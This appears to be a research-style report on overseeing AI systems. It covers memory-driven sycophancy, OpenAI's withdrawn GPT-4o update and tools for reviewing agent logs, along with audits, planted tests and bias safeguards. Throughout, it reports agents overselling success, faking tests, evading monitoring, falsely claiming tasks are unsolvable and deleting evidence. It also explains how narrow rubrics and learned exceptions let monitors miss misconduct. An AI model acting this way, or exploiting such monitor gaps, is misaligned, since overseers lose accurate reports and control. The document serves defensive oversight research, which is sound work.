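Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, dealt with this problem by counting only the options that would be useful to the particular user. Their test, PRISK, combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice. They pooled the options that models suggested to any of the 50 users, typically about 20 per question, and marked which ones would suit each user. The score is the share of a user's suitable options that the model's answers included. In one sample case, 33 options suited the user and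 Gemini 2.5 Flash included 11 of them, for a score of 33%.

Averaging the scores of the 13 models gives these results:

| What the model knew about the user | Share of useful options included |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% |
| Retrieved memories | 55% |
| A profile | 43% |
| Both | 40% |

Wang and colleagues report this as an average degradation of 41.7%. That figure is the difference in percentage points between the unrounded values in the first and last rows. In relative terms, the models lost about half of the useful options they had included before.

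The size of the loss is less certain than its direction. In a separate statistical analysis of 200 user-question pairs, Wang and colleagues attribute a drop of only 5.5 points to the profile and 2.5 to memory. A language model also classified which options were useful, although human annotators agreed with its classifications about 84% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then told five of the models to consider, before answering, whether they needed the personal information. This greatly reduced irrelevant mentions of the user's life. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding them rose from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. But its share of useful options rose only from 30.6% to 38.9%, compared with 83.0% when it knew nothing about the user. An assistant can stop mentioning a reviewer's interests while those interests still limit what it suggests, which makes the narrowing harder to notice.

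### When a remembered belief outweighs the evidence

An overseer needs correct answers as well as varied ones. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. It is usually a response to something the user has just said, but a model with memory can also respond this way to something the user said months ago.

In the PRISK tests, a profile or memory made models much more likely to adopt the user's point of view. A language model rated how well the answers resisted sycophancy, and the average rating, rescaled to 0–100, fell from about 87 to 25. The headline figure of 61.7% is again a difference in points. When the researchers reversed the preference in a user's profile, 94.8% of the responses switched to the opposite side, so the answers depended on the content of the preference.

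In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether remembered beliefs also lead to factual errors. In one task, the earlier conversation contained a familiar but misleading idea, and the user later asked a neutral factual question. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of these questions correctly without memory, 56% to 63% with the memory systems, and 62% with the full conversation. Providing the full conversation is therefore not a reliable remedy, even though it preserved variety in the tests by Tan and colleagues. The results may differ because Xiang and colleagues wrote their histories so that a belief would point towards a wrong answer, while Tan and colleagues scattered one preference among dozens of unrelated conversations.

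Another task set a user's preference against evidence that was also in the conversation. For example, a user might have a favourite laptop when another laptop has better specifications. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy ranged from under 1% with one memory system to 84% with another that retrieved passages of the original conversation. It was 60% when the model was given the full conversation. Some failures occurred because the memory system kept the preference but lost the evidence. In tests with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the LightMem memory system retrieved the user's preference without the contrary evidence in 89% of cases, and the model answered none of those correctly. A reviewer's assistant could likewise retain the reviewer's suspicion of an agent but lose the log evidence that cleared it.

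Qwen3-8B often answered wrongly even after the memory system had found the relevant information. Such cases made up 61% to 62% of all its errors with three of the systems. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system. When evidence and preference conflicted and the model had the full conversation, a warning to use memory only when appropriate improved accuracy by 32 points. But such warnings also made the model 13 to 21 points worse at using preferences that did apply.

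Memory systems also had trouble when a user's preferences changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash relied on an outdated preference in 16% of cases when given the full conversation, and in 22% to 49% of cases with memory systems. If an organisation moves a reviewer from deletions to leaks, the assistant may continue to favour deletions.

### Which sources an assistant finds and cites

The tests so far concern advice, opinions and factual questions. Overseers also need to know whether memory changes which evidence an assistant shows them. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In it, six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles, and only a short note about the user changed.

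A note that the user liked to read a certain publisher raised the chance that this publisher was among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. A note that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect, so the content of the note mattered. The effect varied with the number of sources a model cited. The Claude models usually cited six or seven of the ten articles, and the note mostly moved the preferred publisher up the list. The GPT models cited about three, so the note often determined whether the preferred publisher appeared at all. With GPT-6 Luna, the note raised the share of answers citing a preferred right-leaning publisher from 8% to 58%.

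Another note described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election's integrity. It raised the share of answers citing an article that contained misinformation or a conspiracy theory by 6.3 points on average. The whole increase came from the Claude models, particularly Opus 5.5, which cited such articles in 54% of answers with the note and 24% without it. The OpenAI models never cited them. The result suggests that storing a user's theory can lead a model to cite material that supports it, though citing an article doesn't mean endorsing it.

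If log review works the same way, a note about deletion could move deletion cases to the top of a summary or push other cases out of a short one. However, Hagar's search results were fixed, so the experiment shows how memory affects citation, not retrieval.

In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) tested how a user's belief affects retrieval, although the belief came from the question and not from memory. Models searched small collections of fictional documents to answer questions such as who wrote a certain book of tables. In one version, the user named the wrong person, admitted to being unsure and asked the model to check. This made GPT-5.6 Luna 55.5 points less likely to retrieve any document supporting the right answer, and GPT-5.6 Sol 41 points less likely. Their accuracy fell by similar amounts. One likely reason is that the models included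 the suggested name in their searches, and the search tool matched keywords. Leung and Urminsky found that people's own searches can narrow their results in a similar way.

For the four Claude models in this comparison, the chance of bringing up such a document changed by no more than two points. But one of them, Haiku 4.5, still became 15 points less accurate, so a model can find the contrary evidence and follow the user anyway. Telling the models to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis helped several of them, including both GPT models, but it made MiniMax M2.5 open contrary evidence more often and answer less accurately. These results show that a user's belief can narrow a search, but the effect depends heavily on the model. They don't show whether a belief stored weeks earlier would have the same influence as one in the question.

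Some research agents already use information about a person to plan their searches. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that infers a scientist's interests from papers the scientist selects, then suggests ways to tailor a literature report. The suggestions the scientist accepts help determine the search terms. Personalised suggestions conflicted with the question more often than generic ones did (15.9% compared with 6.5% for GPT-4.1, one of the models tested). The agent also runs several searches, while the system it builds on ran one, so it might find a wider range of papers despite the tailoring.

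*Personalized Deep Research* (2026) describes a system that also uses the user's profile to decide when to stop collecting evidence, so a reviewer's expectations could shorten a search as well as steer it. In the reported tests, retrieval was more useful and reports were more relevant, but a report can be highly relevant to a reviewer's usual interests and still omit everything else. PDR-Bench, a test for such agents, doesn't measure these omissions either. It scores how well a report fits the user, its general quality and its factual support, according to *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026). No published study seems to have measured whether a research agent retrieves a narrower range of sources as it learns about its user.

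The benchmarks also leave out the feedback loop between the assistant's answers and the reviewer's choices. Tan and colleagues used fixed conversation histories, and Hagar started a new session for every question. In ordinary use, a reviewer might accept a suggestion about deletion, the assistant might store that as further evidence of interest, and the next answer might be narrower still. The studies support the step from a stored preference to a narrower answer, but they do not show what happens when the cycle repeats many times.

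### Learning from everyone's ratings

A well-documented failure of retraining led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. To train such a model, the company has it write answers to a prompt, scores them using several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

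The weight given to reviewers' ratings relative to accuracy matters because people may prefer a less accurate answer. Suppose a model can write two summaries of a log. An accuracy check gives the first 1.0 and the second 0.6, but the second matches what reviewers expected, so they rate it 1.0 on average and the first 0.5. If ratings make up 30% of the total score and accuracy the rest, the accurate summary scores 0.85 and the agreeable one 0.72. At 50%, the agreeable summary scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. A moderate change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even if every rating stays the same.

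OpenAI thinks something similar happened when the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the model more sycophantic still. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to limit the harm, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

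This was OpenAI's early assessment, not a controlled experiment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

Before release, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and found that they seemed to like it. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so OpenAI was testing the model partly with the same kind of signal that had helped train it. By the definition used here, this was not an independent check, because users' preference for agreeable answers could affect both the training and the test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. None of the company's pre-release tests specifically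 measured sycophancy.

A company that retrains a review tool on the summaries its reviewers accept, and then judges the tool by the share they accept, would have the same problem. That share could rise because the summaries became more accurate or because they moved closer to what reviewers expected.

Retraining spreads such an error widely. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. But a change that affects everyone is easier to notice, and OpenAI recognised this one within days. If one reviewer's assistant gradually narrows its answers because of what it remembers, colleagues' assistants may not change. The reviewer could check by asking the same question with memory switched off, but would first need a reason to suspect that something was missing.

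## Reviewing AI systems: tools that learn from reviewers' labels

Some tools for reviewing AI agents keep what they learn in a rubric that the reviewer can read and edit, whereas a reviewer may never see the notes that an assistant stores about them. A rubric is a written test for one behaviour, such as deleting files without permission. A language model, called a judge, applies it to each log, or transcript.

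Unlike a police patrol, a judge can examine all 10,000 logs, so no log goes unread because it was ranked low. But the judge checks only for the behaviour described in the rubric. If the rubric is about deletion, the judge will correctly label a log with a faked test "no match". Any narrowing therefore comes from which rubrics the reviewer writes and how their wording changes.

### How Docent rewrites a rubric

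Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025) launched Docent, one of the best-known tools of this kind, in *Introducing Docent*. Their organisation, Transluce, reports in *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI* that more than 25 organisations have used Docent, including Anthropic and the AI evaluator METR, and that it contributed to safety analysis before Claude 4's release.

Transluce's documentation describes how Docent refines a rubric:

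1. The reviewer describes a behaviour in ordinary words, which need not be precise.
2. A language model samples some logs and drafts a rubric with a detailed procedure for the judge.
3. The model points out ambiguous cases and asks about them. For deletion, it might ask whether an agent's own temporary files count.
4. The reviewer answers, or labels logs that the judge got wrong.
5. The model rewrites the rubric to fix those disagreements.
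6. The reviewer runs the final rubric on the whole collection and counts the matches.

This process is useful because people often recognise cheating more easily than they can define it, and judges tend to take a rubric's wording literally. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann adds that people disagree about what counts as sycophancy, and suggests asking human experts to comment on the rubrics. It is much harder to ask experts to comment on a ranking learned from clicks.

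However, as with a ranking, missed cases are harder to correct than false alarms. Suppose an agent destroys a file by overwriting it with an empty one, and the judge finds no match because the rubric covers only delete commands. A reviewer who checks only the matches will never see this case.

Willison (2024) passes on advice from the consultant Hamel Husain to build a judge around one expert's labels, because several experts would be less consistent. Consistent labels are easier to learn from, but the judge also learns that expert's blind spots.

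### From rubrics to analysis plans

Transluce no longer recommends rubric refinement as a main way of working, but keeps its page on the method for people who already have rubrics. It now promotes analysis plans, which it announced in June 2026. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a coding agent that turns the reviewer's question into a short program made up of query steps and reading steps. Query steps select logs using recorded facts, such as the score of the agent under review. In reading steps, a language model examines the selected material and cites the passages that support its answers.

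In a demonstration, Transluce looked for cheating on SWE-rebench, a test of software engineering. A query selected 200 runs in which the agent had solved its task, and a model rated each for signs of cheating. Transluce found instances of cheating in about 15 minutes.

Selecting successful runs makes sense for checking whether cheating has inflated the scores, but it leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed, which would matter to an overseer. This omission is visible in a line of code in the plan, so Kotzen's rule is easier to apply here than to a ranking learned from clicks.

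The reviewer still has to look at the plan. According to Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, query steps run by default, and users can choose to approve reading steps automatically. It also warns that a model asked to compare two logs is likely to report a difference even when there isn't a valid one. It recommends using such comparisons to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by having the model measure each log separately.

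An analysis plan is also less adaptive than rubric refinement. It changes when the reviewer asks the coding agent to revise it, so a label doesn't automatically alter the next search. A coding agent with memory could still carry a reviewer's interests from one plan to the next, but that memory would be part of the coding agent, not Docent.

### Reading logs before building the scanner

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, built a similar tool, Inspect Scout, with the company Meridian Labs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) explains how to use it. The paper defines a scanner as any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, whether it searches for words or uses a language model. The seven steps are to define the purpose, organise the logs, explore them, refine the question, build a scanner,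 validate it and use the results.

Exploration includes reading logs by hand, a step that Dubois and colleagues say people are often tempted to rush or skip. They suggest choosing logs of different lengths, logs of both successes and failures, and any success that took suspiciously few steps. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a shorter guide, also advises reading at least a few samples.

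In their main example, a model had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The researchers read low-scoring logs and found that agents were declining steps as too dangerous or stopping halfway. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but agents also refused in many other words, so they built a scanner that used a language model to sort logs into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal.

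On 400 logs labeled by a researcher, the scanner assigned the right category 99.0% of the time. While checking these results, the researchers noticed that some agents had abandoned the task, claiming that it was unsolvable or that the software environment was broken. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include such cases. A scanner's labels can therefore match a reviewer's almost perfectly even when the definition they share is incomplete.

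For validation, Dubois and colleagues recommend that people label logs without seeing the scanner's output or knowing what the researchers expect. The sample should include logs that the scanner did not flag. They also suggest giving the scanner an "other" category for cases that don't fit the rubric. However, they acknowledge that much of the knowledge in this field comes from informal experience, and that nobody has established how large a validation sample should be.

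*Transect* (2026), a newer tool built on Inspect Scout, turns a long log into a report that links its findings to the original passages. It uses one configuration, which can include definitions of the agent's activities, for a whole family of evaluations. This makes the reports easy to compare, but a category missing from the configuration may be missing from every report.

### When grading changes the standard

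In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this kind of change "criteria drift", meaning that people revise their standards as they grade. They observed it in nine professionals who built software with language models. Each spent up to 40 minutes with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, has the user grade outputs as good or bad, and chooses the automatic checks that best match the grades. The standard task was to check a model's lists of well-known people and other entities mentioned in 100 tweets.

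Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every listed entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. Another had to decide whether an output could include "Nike" if the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike. One participant twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing the output was bad.

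Shankar and colleagues describe a "catch-22" in which people need criteria to grade outputs but discover their criteria by grading. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme after seeing students' common mistakes. If a log reviewer starts with a rule against deletion and adds a rule against faked tests after reading about one, the new standard is better. Treating every change in criteria as an error would prevent the reviewer from learning.

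The change from "all" to "most" is more worrying, because the standard moved towards what the model was already doing. If agents routinely exceed their permissions in small ways, a reviewer may start to see this as normal. The agents' behaviour would then be changing the standard used to judge it, so the reviewer would no longer be an independent check.

An organisation can't tell learning from this kind of accommodation by counting changed labels. It could instead give two groups of reviewers the same logs in different orders and compare their final standards. If the group that began with many minor violations ended up more lenient, the order of the logs would have affected its standard. In Roegiest's legal review study, people's judgements of a document also depended on how the system selected documents for them.

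Shankar and colleagues' study can't show whether the participants' later criteria were better, since there was no agreed standard to compare them with. Nine volunteers recruited on Twitter are also too few to estimate how common drift is. But Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, also found drift among experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching, and in criteria written by five language models.

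After seeing outputs, all three groups in that study based criteria on features explicitly present in the outputs, and the groups' criteria became more alike. The experts and ordinary users also wrote criteria in response to errors or gaps, but the models did not. A rubric that a model drafts from sample logs may therefore miss something an agent should have done but didn't, such as warning its user about a failed test.

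Drift also causes problems for a tool that learns from old labels. Suppose a reviewer marks 12 logs with skipped tests as harmless, then sees the damage a skipped test can do and marks the next eight as misconduct. If the tool chooses the rubric that fits the most labels, it will follow the old standard, which fits 12 of the 20, although the reviewer has abandoned it. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to relabel the first 12 logs.

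### Reviewers and an AI judge of video ads

Reviewers may also come to count something as a problem because an AI judge has pointed it out. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues studied this at Anoki, a company that generates short video ads from online product listings (*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, 2026). Five of its reviewers checked 120 ads (562 scenes) for problems such as an extra pocket on a pair of trousers. They saw an AI judge's findings on screen and had to accept or reject each one. Accepting a finding copied it into the reviewer's own answer.

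Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's findings about products. In a separate test on 120 scenes from other ads, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, 26 of the 56 scenes the judge flagged were defective, a precision of 0.46. Precision depends on how common defects are, and the two sets of ads may have differed, so the gap between these figures doesn't by itself show that reviewers accepted far too many findings.

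In the separate test, the judge caught 26 of 29 defective scenes and wrongly flagged 30 of 91 good ones. It flagged 47% of the scenes in that test and 70% in the main review. If its error rates were the same in both, about 65% of the scenes in the main review were defective and about 84% of its flags were correct. An acceptance rate of 75% would then be slightly too low.

A second comparison makes over-trust look more likely. Two people reviewed 60 of the ads (280 scenes) without seeing the findings. One was new to the ads, while the other had reviewed them two weeks earlier with the findings on screen.

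| Measure on the 60 ads | Findings shown | Findings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the product marked wrong | 58% (majority of reviewers) | 26% (average of two reviewers) |
| The same measure for the person who did both | 57% | 19% |
| Median time per review | 4.1 minutes | 2.9 minutes |

If 26% is close to the true rate of defects, and the judge flagged about 70% of these scenes too, at most about 37% of its flags could be correct. Reviewers who accepted 75% of those flags would then have accepted many false alarms. The true figure could lie between these two estimates or outside them, because no independent person labelled the scenes in the main review.

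People who worked without the findings probably missed some real defects. The reviewer who worked both with and without them marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads when the findings were hidden, but only 12% in the last 20, while the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings shown, the same reviewer marked 61% and 59% of scenes in those ads. Haste doesn't explain the whole gap, because even when reviews without the findings took at least 4.1 minutes, only 35% of scenes were marked, compared with 65% by the majority on the same ads.

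Reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 lines that another judge had flagged for mispronunciation, so they did not accept everything. Their trust in the product judge may therefore reflect its accuracy, or the difficulty of checking small visual details.

The reviewers also marked more similar shares of scenes when they could see the findings. With the findings hidden, the reviewer who worked under both conditions marked 19% of scenes, so the other must have marked about 33%. With the findings shown, that same reviewer marked 59% of scenes in the ads that colleagues also reviewed, and the colleagues marked 64%. Reviewers with similar totals may still have marked different scenes, and Agarwaal and colleagues did not report scene-by-scene agreement for the reviews done with the findings hidden.

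Scenes that several people reviewed with the findings shown give a more revealing comparison. Of the 29 product problems that reviewers marked but the judge had not flagged, 26 were marked by only one reviewer. Of the 260 marked problems that the judge had flagged, only 30 were. Perhaps the flagged defects were real and easy to confirm once pointed out. But if the judge was wrong, the reviewers shared its mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence. Microsoft's *Rubric refinement workflow* offers a view that hides an AI judge's grades while people enter their own, to avoid this kind of influence.

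The study's design can't show whether the findings helped reviewers or led them to trust the tool too much. The researchers did not randomly assign ads to the two conditions, only two people worked without the findings, and the one person who worked both with and without them always saw the findings first. Agarwaal and colleagues suggest a larger study in which more reviewers work both ways. The results are also limited to one company's ads for 20 products.

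The judge did not learn from reviewers' votes during the study, but the two estimates of its accuracy show what could happen if it did. Suppose each flagged scene counts as one finding and reviewers accept 75 of every 100. If 84 of the 100 were correct, the judge would learn from at least nine wrongly rejected findings. If only 37 were correct, at least 38 of the 75 accepted findings would be false, and training on them would teach the judge to repeat its mistakes. The company couldn't distinguish these cases by the acceptance rate, which is the same in both.

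### Known and unknown behaviours

Labels are most useful when reviewers already know what they want to measure. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used detailed judges to search 8,600 real transcripts for agents overselling success, for example by declaring unfinished work complete, or weakening monitoring or review without permission. In SWE-chat, a public dataset, severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of sessions and severe cases of evading monitoring in 1.9%. Disagreements over borderline cases are valuable for this sort of measurement because they make the definition more precise.

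Shankar and colleagues' tests of EvalGen also suggest that human input can improve a judge, though not always. For product descriptions, people chose the criteria and graded 16 outputs. The resulting checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, compared with 49% for a system that generated its own criteria. Both systems wrongly rejected 39% of the good outputs. For medical summaries, both caught only 33% of the bad outputs.

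But Transluce's two percentages would be the same even if agents had also leaked passwords in a tenth of the sessions. The idea for those categories came from a blog post by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, so a person had noticed the general problem before anyone built judges to measure it.

Tools can also help find unknown behaviours. *Introducing Docent* reports that GPT-4o, after repeatedly failing a task, began producing nonsense about "chestnut facts". To find behaviour that nobody would have written a rubric for, a reviewer has to ask a broad question, such as what was strange about each log, and follow up odd answers.

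Even a broad search can lose rare cases. In one example in Transluce's documentation, one model summarises the mistakes in each of 100 transcripts in one or two sentences, and another sorts the summaries into five to ten categories. If an agent deletes several files and leaks a password, a short summary may mention only the deletions. Even if the summary mentions the leak, the second model may group a leak that occurs only once with a different problem.

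Learning from labels could make new behaviour harder to find. Suppose a reviewer uses a broad rubric for suspicious deletions, and the judge flags dozens of agents for clearing temporary folders. The reviewer marks these cases as harmless, and the tool adds an exception for temporary folders. Later, an agent saves evidence of its misconduct in a temporary folder and deletes it. The exception was right for every log the reviewer had seen, but it hides this one. Dubois and colleagues warn against fitting a rubric too closely to particular examples, but they don't test how often this makes a scanner miss something new.

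No published study seems to have measured whether reviewers of agent logs find fewer kinds of misconduct when their tool learns from their labels, or tested whether rubrics refined by different reviewers miss the same logs, or whether a learning tool speeds up criteria drift. The question about rubrics would be fairly easy to answer. Several reviewers could separately refine the same draft rubric for one behaviour, and researchers could run every version on logs with known answers. If the refined rubrics missed the same logs more often than rubrics the reviewers had written from scratch, the shared draft or the way the tool rewrites rubrics would be a likely cause.

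## Safeguards and what each can and cannot detect

An organisation that uses a learning tool can look for narrowing in its own reviews without waiting for such research. The table ranks eight safeguards by the strength of their evidence. The last three are only proposals, because no published trial seems to have tested them on reviewers in this form.

| Rank | Safeguard | What it can detect or limit | Evidence |
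|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random audit | Any hidden problem that is common enough | The mathematics of sampling |
| 2 | Planted test items | Misses of known kinds of problem | Blind tests in forensic laboratories |
| 3 | Judging before seeing the tool's view | The tool's influence on verdicts | Small experiments with experts, modest effects |
| 4 | Results chosen for variety | Repetition of one kind of item | Simulations, and related experiments with searchers |
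| 5 | Coverage display | Neglect of known categories | Two experiments with conflicting results |
| 6 | Second reviewer with a separate profile | Misses due to one reviewer's profile | Proposal, with related experiments on second opinions |
| 7 | Second ranking that never learns | Changes due to learning | Proposal, though researchers measure narrowing this way |
| 8 | Record of what was shown, and a reset | The origin of a slant | Proposal |

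### Random audits

In a random audit, reviewers read a random sample of the items the tool did not put forward. Suppose the team with 10,000 logs and time for 1,000 reads the 800 that the tool ranks highest, then 200 drawn at random from the other 9,200. If a hidden problem affects 0.5% of those 9,200, or 46 logs, each draw has a 99.5% chance of missing it. The chance that all 200 miss it is 0.995 to the 200th power, or about 37%, so the audit has about a 63% chance of finding at least one case.

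If all 200 logs are clean, the 95% upper bound on the problem's rate is about 1.5%, or some 138 logs, because a sample of 200 would be clean only about 5% of the time at that rate. Dividing three by the sample size gives nearly the same bound for any large sample. Anyone who tells a manager that the audit found nothing should add that more than a hundred bad logs could remain.

Both figures hold only if reviewers recognise every problem they read. If they overlook 20%, as in the earlier example, the chance of finding a case falls from 63% to 55%, and the upper bound rises to about 1.9%, or roughly 170 logs.

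The audit is much weaker against rare problems:

| Problem logs among the 9,200 | Chance that 200 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 138 | 95% | About 200 |
| 46 | 63% | About 580 |
| 5 | 10% | About 4,100 |
| 1 | 2% | 8,740 |

A clean audit of 200 logs offers almost no reassurance if a single leaked password could do serious damage. The team can improve its chances of catching a leak by drawing more heavily from logs where severe harm is possible. Suppose 400 of the 9,200 logs come from agents with access to passwords, and five of those logs contain a leak. Drawing 100 of the 200 logs from that group raises the chance of catching a leak from 10% to 76%. The other 8,800 logs then get only 100 draws, so the upper bound for them doubles to 3%, or 264 logs. Someone also has to know in advance where severe harm could occur.

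Repeating the audit helps if the problem persists. With 10,000 new logs and the same audit every week, a problem that affects 0.5% of logs has a 95% chance of turning up within three weeks. One that affects five logs in 9,200 would take about 28 weeks to reach the same chance, which may be too late.

The audit's main drawback is the reading time it takes. If 5% of the logs that the tool ranked from 801 to 1,000 were serious, the team would lose ten finds by reading the audit sample instead. At the 0.5% rate, the audit would produce one find on average. Reviewers whose managers count their finds will want to skip it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which monitors a system over longer periods and may lead to its redesign. An audit is systemic oversight, so it probably needs a budget that the daily reviewers can't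 spend on something else.

The audit is also hard to time, because a learning tool keeps changing its ranking and nobody knows which 9,200 logs it will pass over until it has chosen its 800. But if reviewers do the audit last, they know they are reading logs the tool rejected and may expect to find nothing. The team could instead draw 200 logs at random from all 10,000 at the start and mix them, unmarked, into the ordinary batches. If the tool doesn't learn from them, about 16 will be among its 800, and the other 184 will still be a random sample of the logs it passed over.

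### Whether the tool should learn from the audit

Audit labels are valuable for training because the tool had no part in choosing the logs. Residents' reports provided similarly independent data for the patrol model, as cardholders' complaints did for the fraud team. But once a tool has learned from a log, its ability to find that log is weak evidence that it can find others.

Drawing a new sample for each audit solves most of this. Once the team has recorded the first week's findings, the tool can learn from those labels, because the second week's audit will use different logs. The single serious log in a sample is usually much more useful to the tool than the 199 harmless ones. If it shows a faked test, the tool can start a separate search from it and may find the other 45. Pooling the audit's labels with thousands of ordinary ones could leave the serious log with little influence on what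 the tool learns, as happened with the fraud investigators' labels.

The team still needs some audit logs that the tool never learns from, so that it can compare successive versions on the same material. Each week, before anyone opens that week's 200 logs, someone outside the team could randomly assign 50 of them to a sealed set, which would hold 200 logs after four weeks. The labels for that set would have to stay out of the training data, the assistant's memory and any examples attached to a rubric.

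Reviewers can pass information from the sealed set to the tool. A reviewer who finds a new kind of misconduct in a sealed log will naturally search for more of it, and the tool will learn from that search. Having different people label the sealed set reduces the problem. If they discover something serious, the team should tell the reviewers and retire that log from the set, because it would be wrong to withhold the discovery just to protect a test. The team should also consult the set rarely, because repeated checks can mislead, as Lewis and colleagues showed for stopping rules in legal review.

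### Planted test items

Airports test baggage screeners with threat image projection, software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and then notifies the screener that it was a test. An oversight team could similarly plant logs of staged misconduct among the real ones. Suppose the team plants 40 logs, the tool includes 30 of them in the 800 it selects for review, and reviewers flag 24 of those 30. The tool missed ten and the reviewers missed six, so the team knows which needs more work. A random audit seldom finds enough misconduct to measure the tool's misses and the reviewers' misses separately.

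The blind fingerprint tests that CSAFE summarised exposed search failures because the laboratory knew whose prints it had planted. In ordinary casework, an examiner who finds no match in the list can't tell whether the source is missing from the files or the search has failed.

With forty planted logs, the overall success rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. For any one of four kinds with ten logs each, the margin would be about 30 points. Making convincing logs takes work, and reviewers may learn to spot the staged ones. The tool must not train on the planted logs, or it will get better specifically at finding staged misconduct.

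Planted items can reveal only the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to plant, so they complement random audits, which can reveal other kinds. Planting items may also help reviewers stay alert, because it makes targets less rare. In laboratory experiments on visual search, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare.

### Judging before seeing the tool's view

*Biased and Biasing* describes a forensic procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner starts with the evidence from the crime scene, not with the suspect, and receives the remaining information in a fixed order. The FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on such an approach partly because the inquiry into the Mayfield error had criticised circular reasoning. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains an expanded version that puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information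 first. For example, a handwriting expert studies the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting.

There is a good deal of evidence that forensic scientists need protection from bias. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that counted 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, that found an influence of confirmation bias. Those studies do not show that changing the order fixes the problem.

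An experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026) supports the principle. Participants estimated a quantity after seeing background information and an anchor, a number that can pull estimates towards it. The average estimate lay 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first, and 68% when the background came first. Seeing the background first reduced the anchor's effect but did not remove it.

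*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the procedure on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw an AI's conclusions from the start, and eight saw them only after recording their own. The two accuracy figures in the table cover the findings on which radiologists usually agree.

| Measure | AI's view shown at once | Own judgement first |
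|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Agreement among radiologists (1 is perfect) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Median time per X-ray | 139 seconds | 152 seconds |

Judging first made the radiologists a little less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The four-point gain when the AI was wrong is within the margin of error. Average times were nearly identical with and without the extra step. The effect was smaller on findings that required immediate care, where it would matter most. Radiologists accepted the AI's flags on these findings 67% of the time when they saw its view at once and 65% of the time when they judged first. On other findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

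The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI, although the AI alone was more accurate than either group. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes a similar pattern in other research. People who decide first rely less on wrong advice, but experts who do so also make less use of AI advice that is better than their own judgement. The paper also cites an exception, a study in which people who decided first were 65% more likely to revise their answers.

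Recording a reviewer's judgement before they see the AI's suggestion may help oversight more by providing a record for comparison than by improving verdicts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall. But because the researchers had the earlier answers, they could also measure how often an expert was right alone and then adopted a wrong estimate from the AI, which was about 7% of the time. The AI's estimate influenced the final estimates nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one did, and it had more influence under time pressure.

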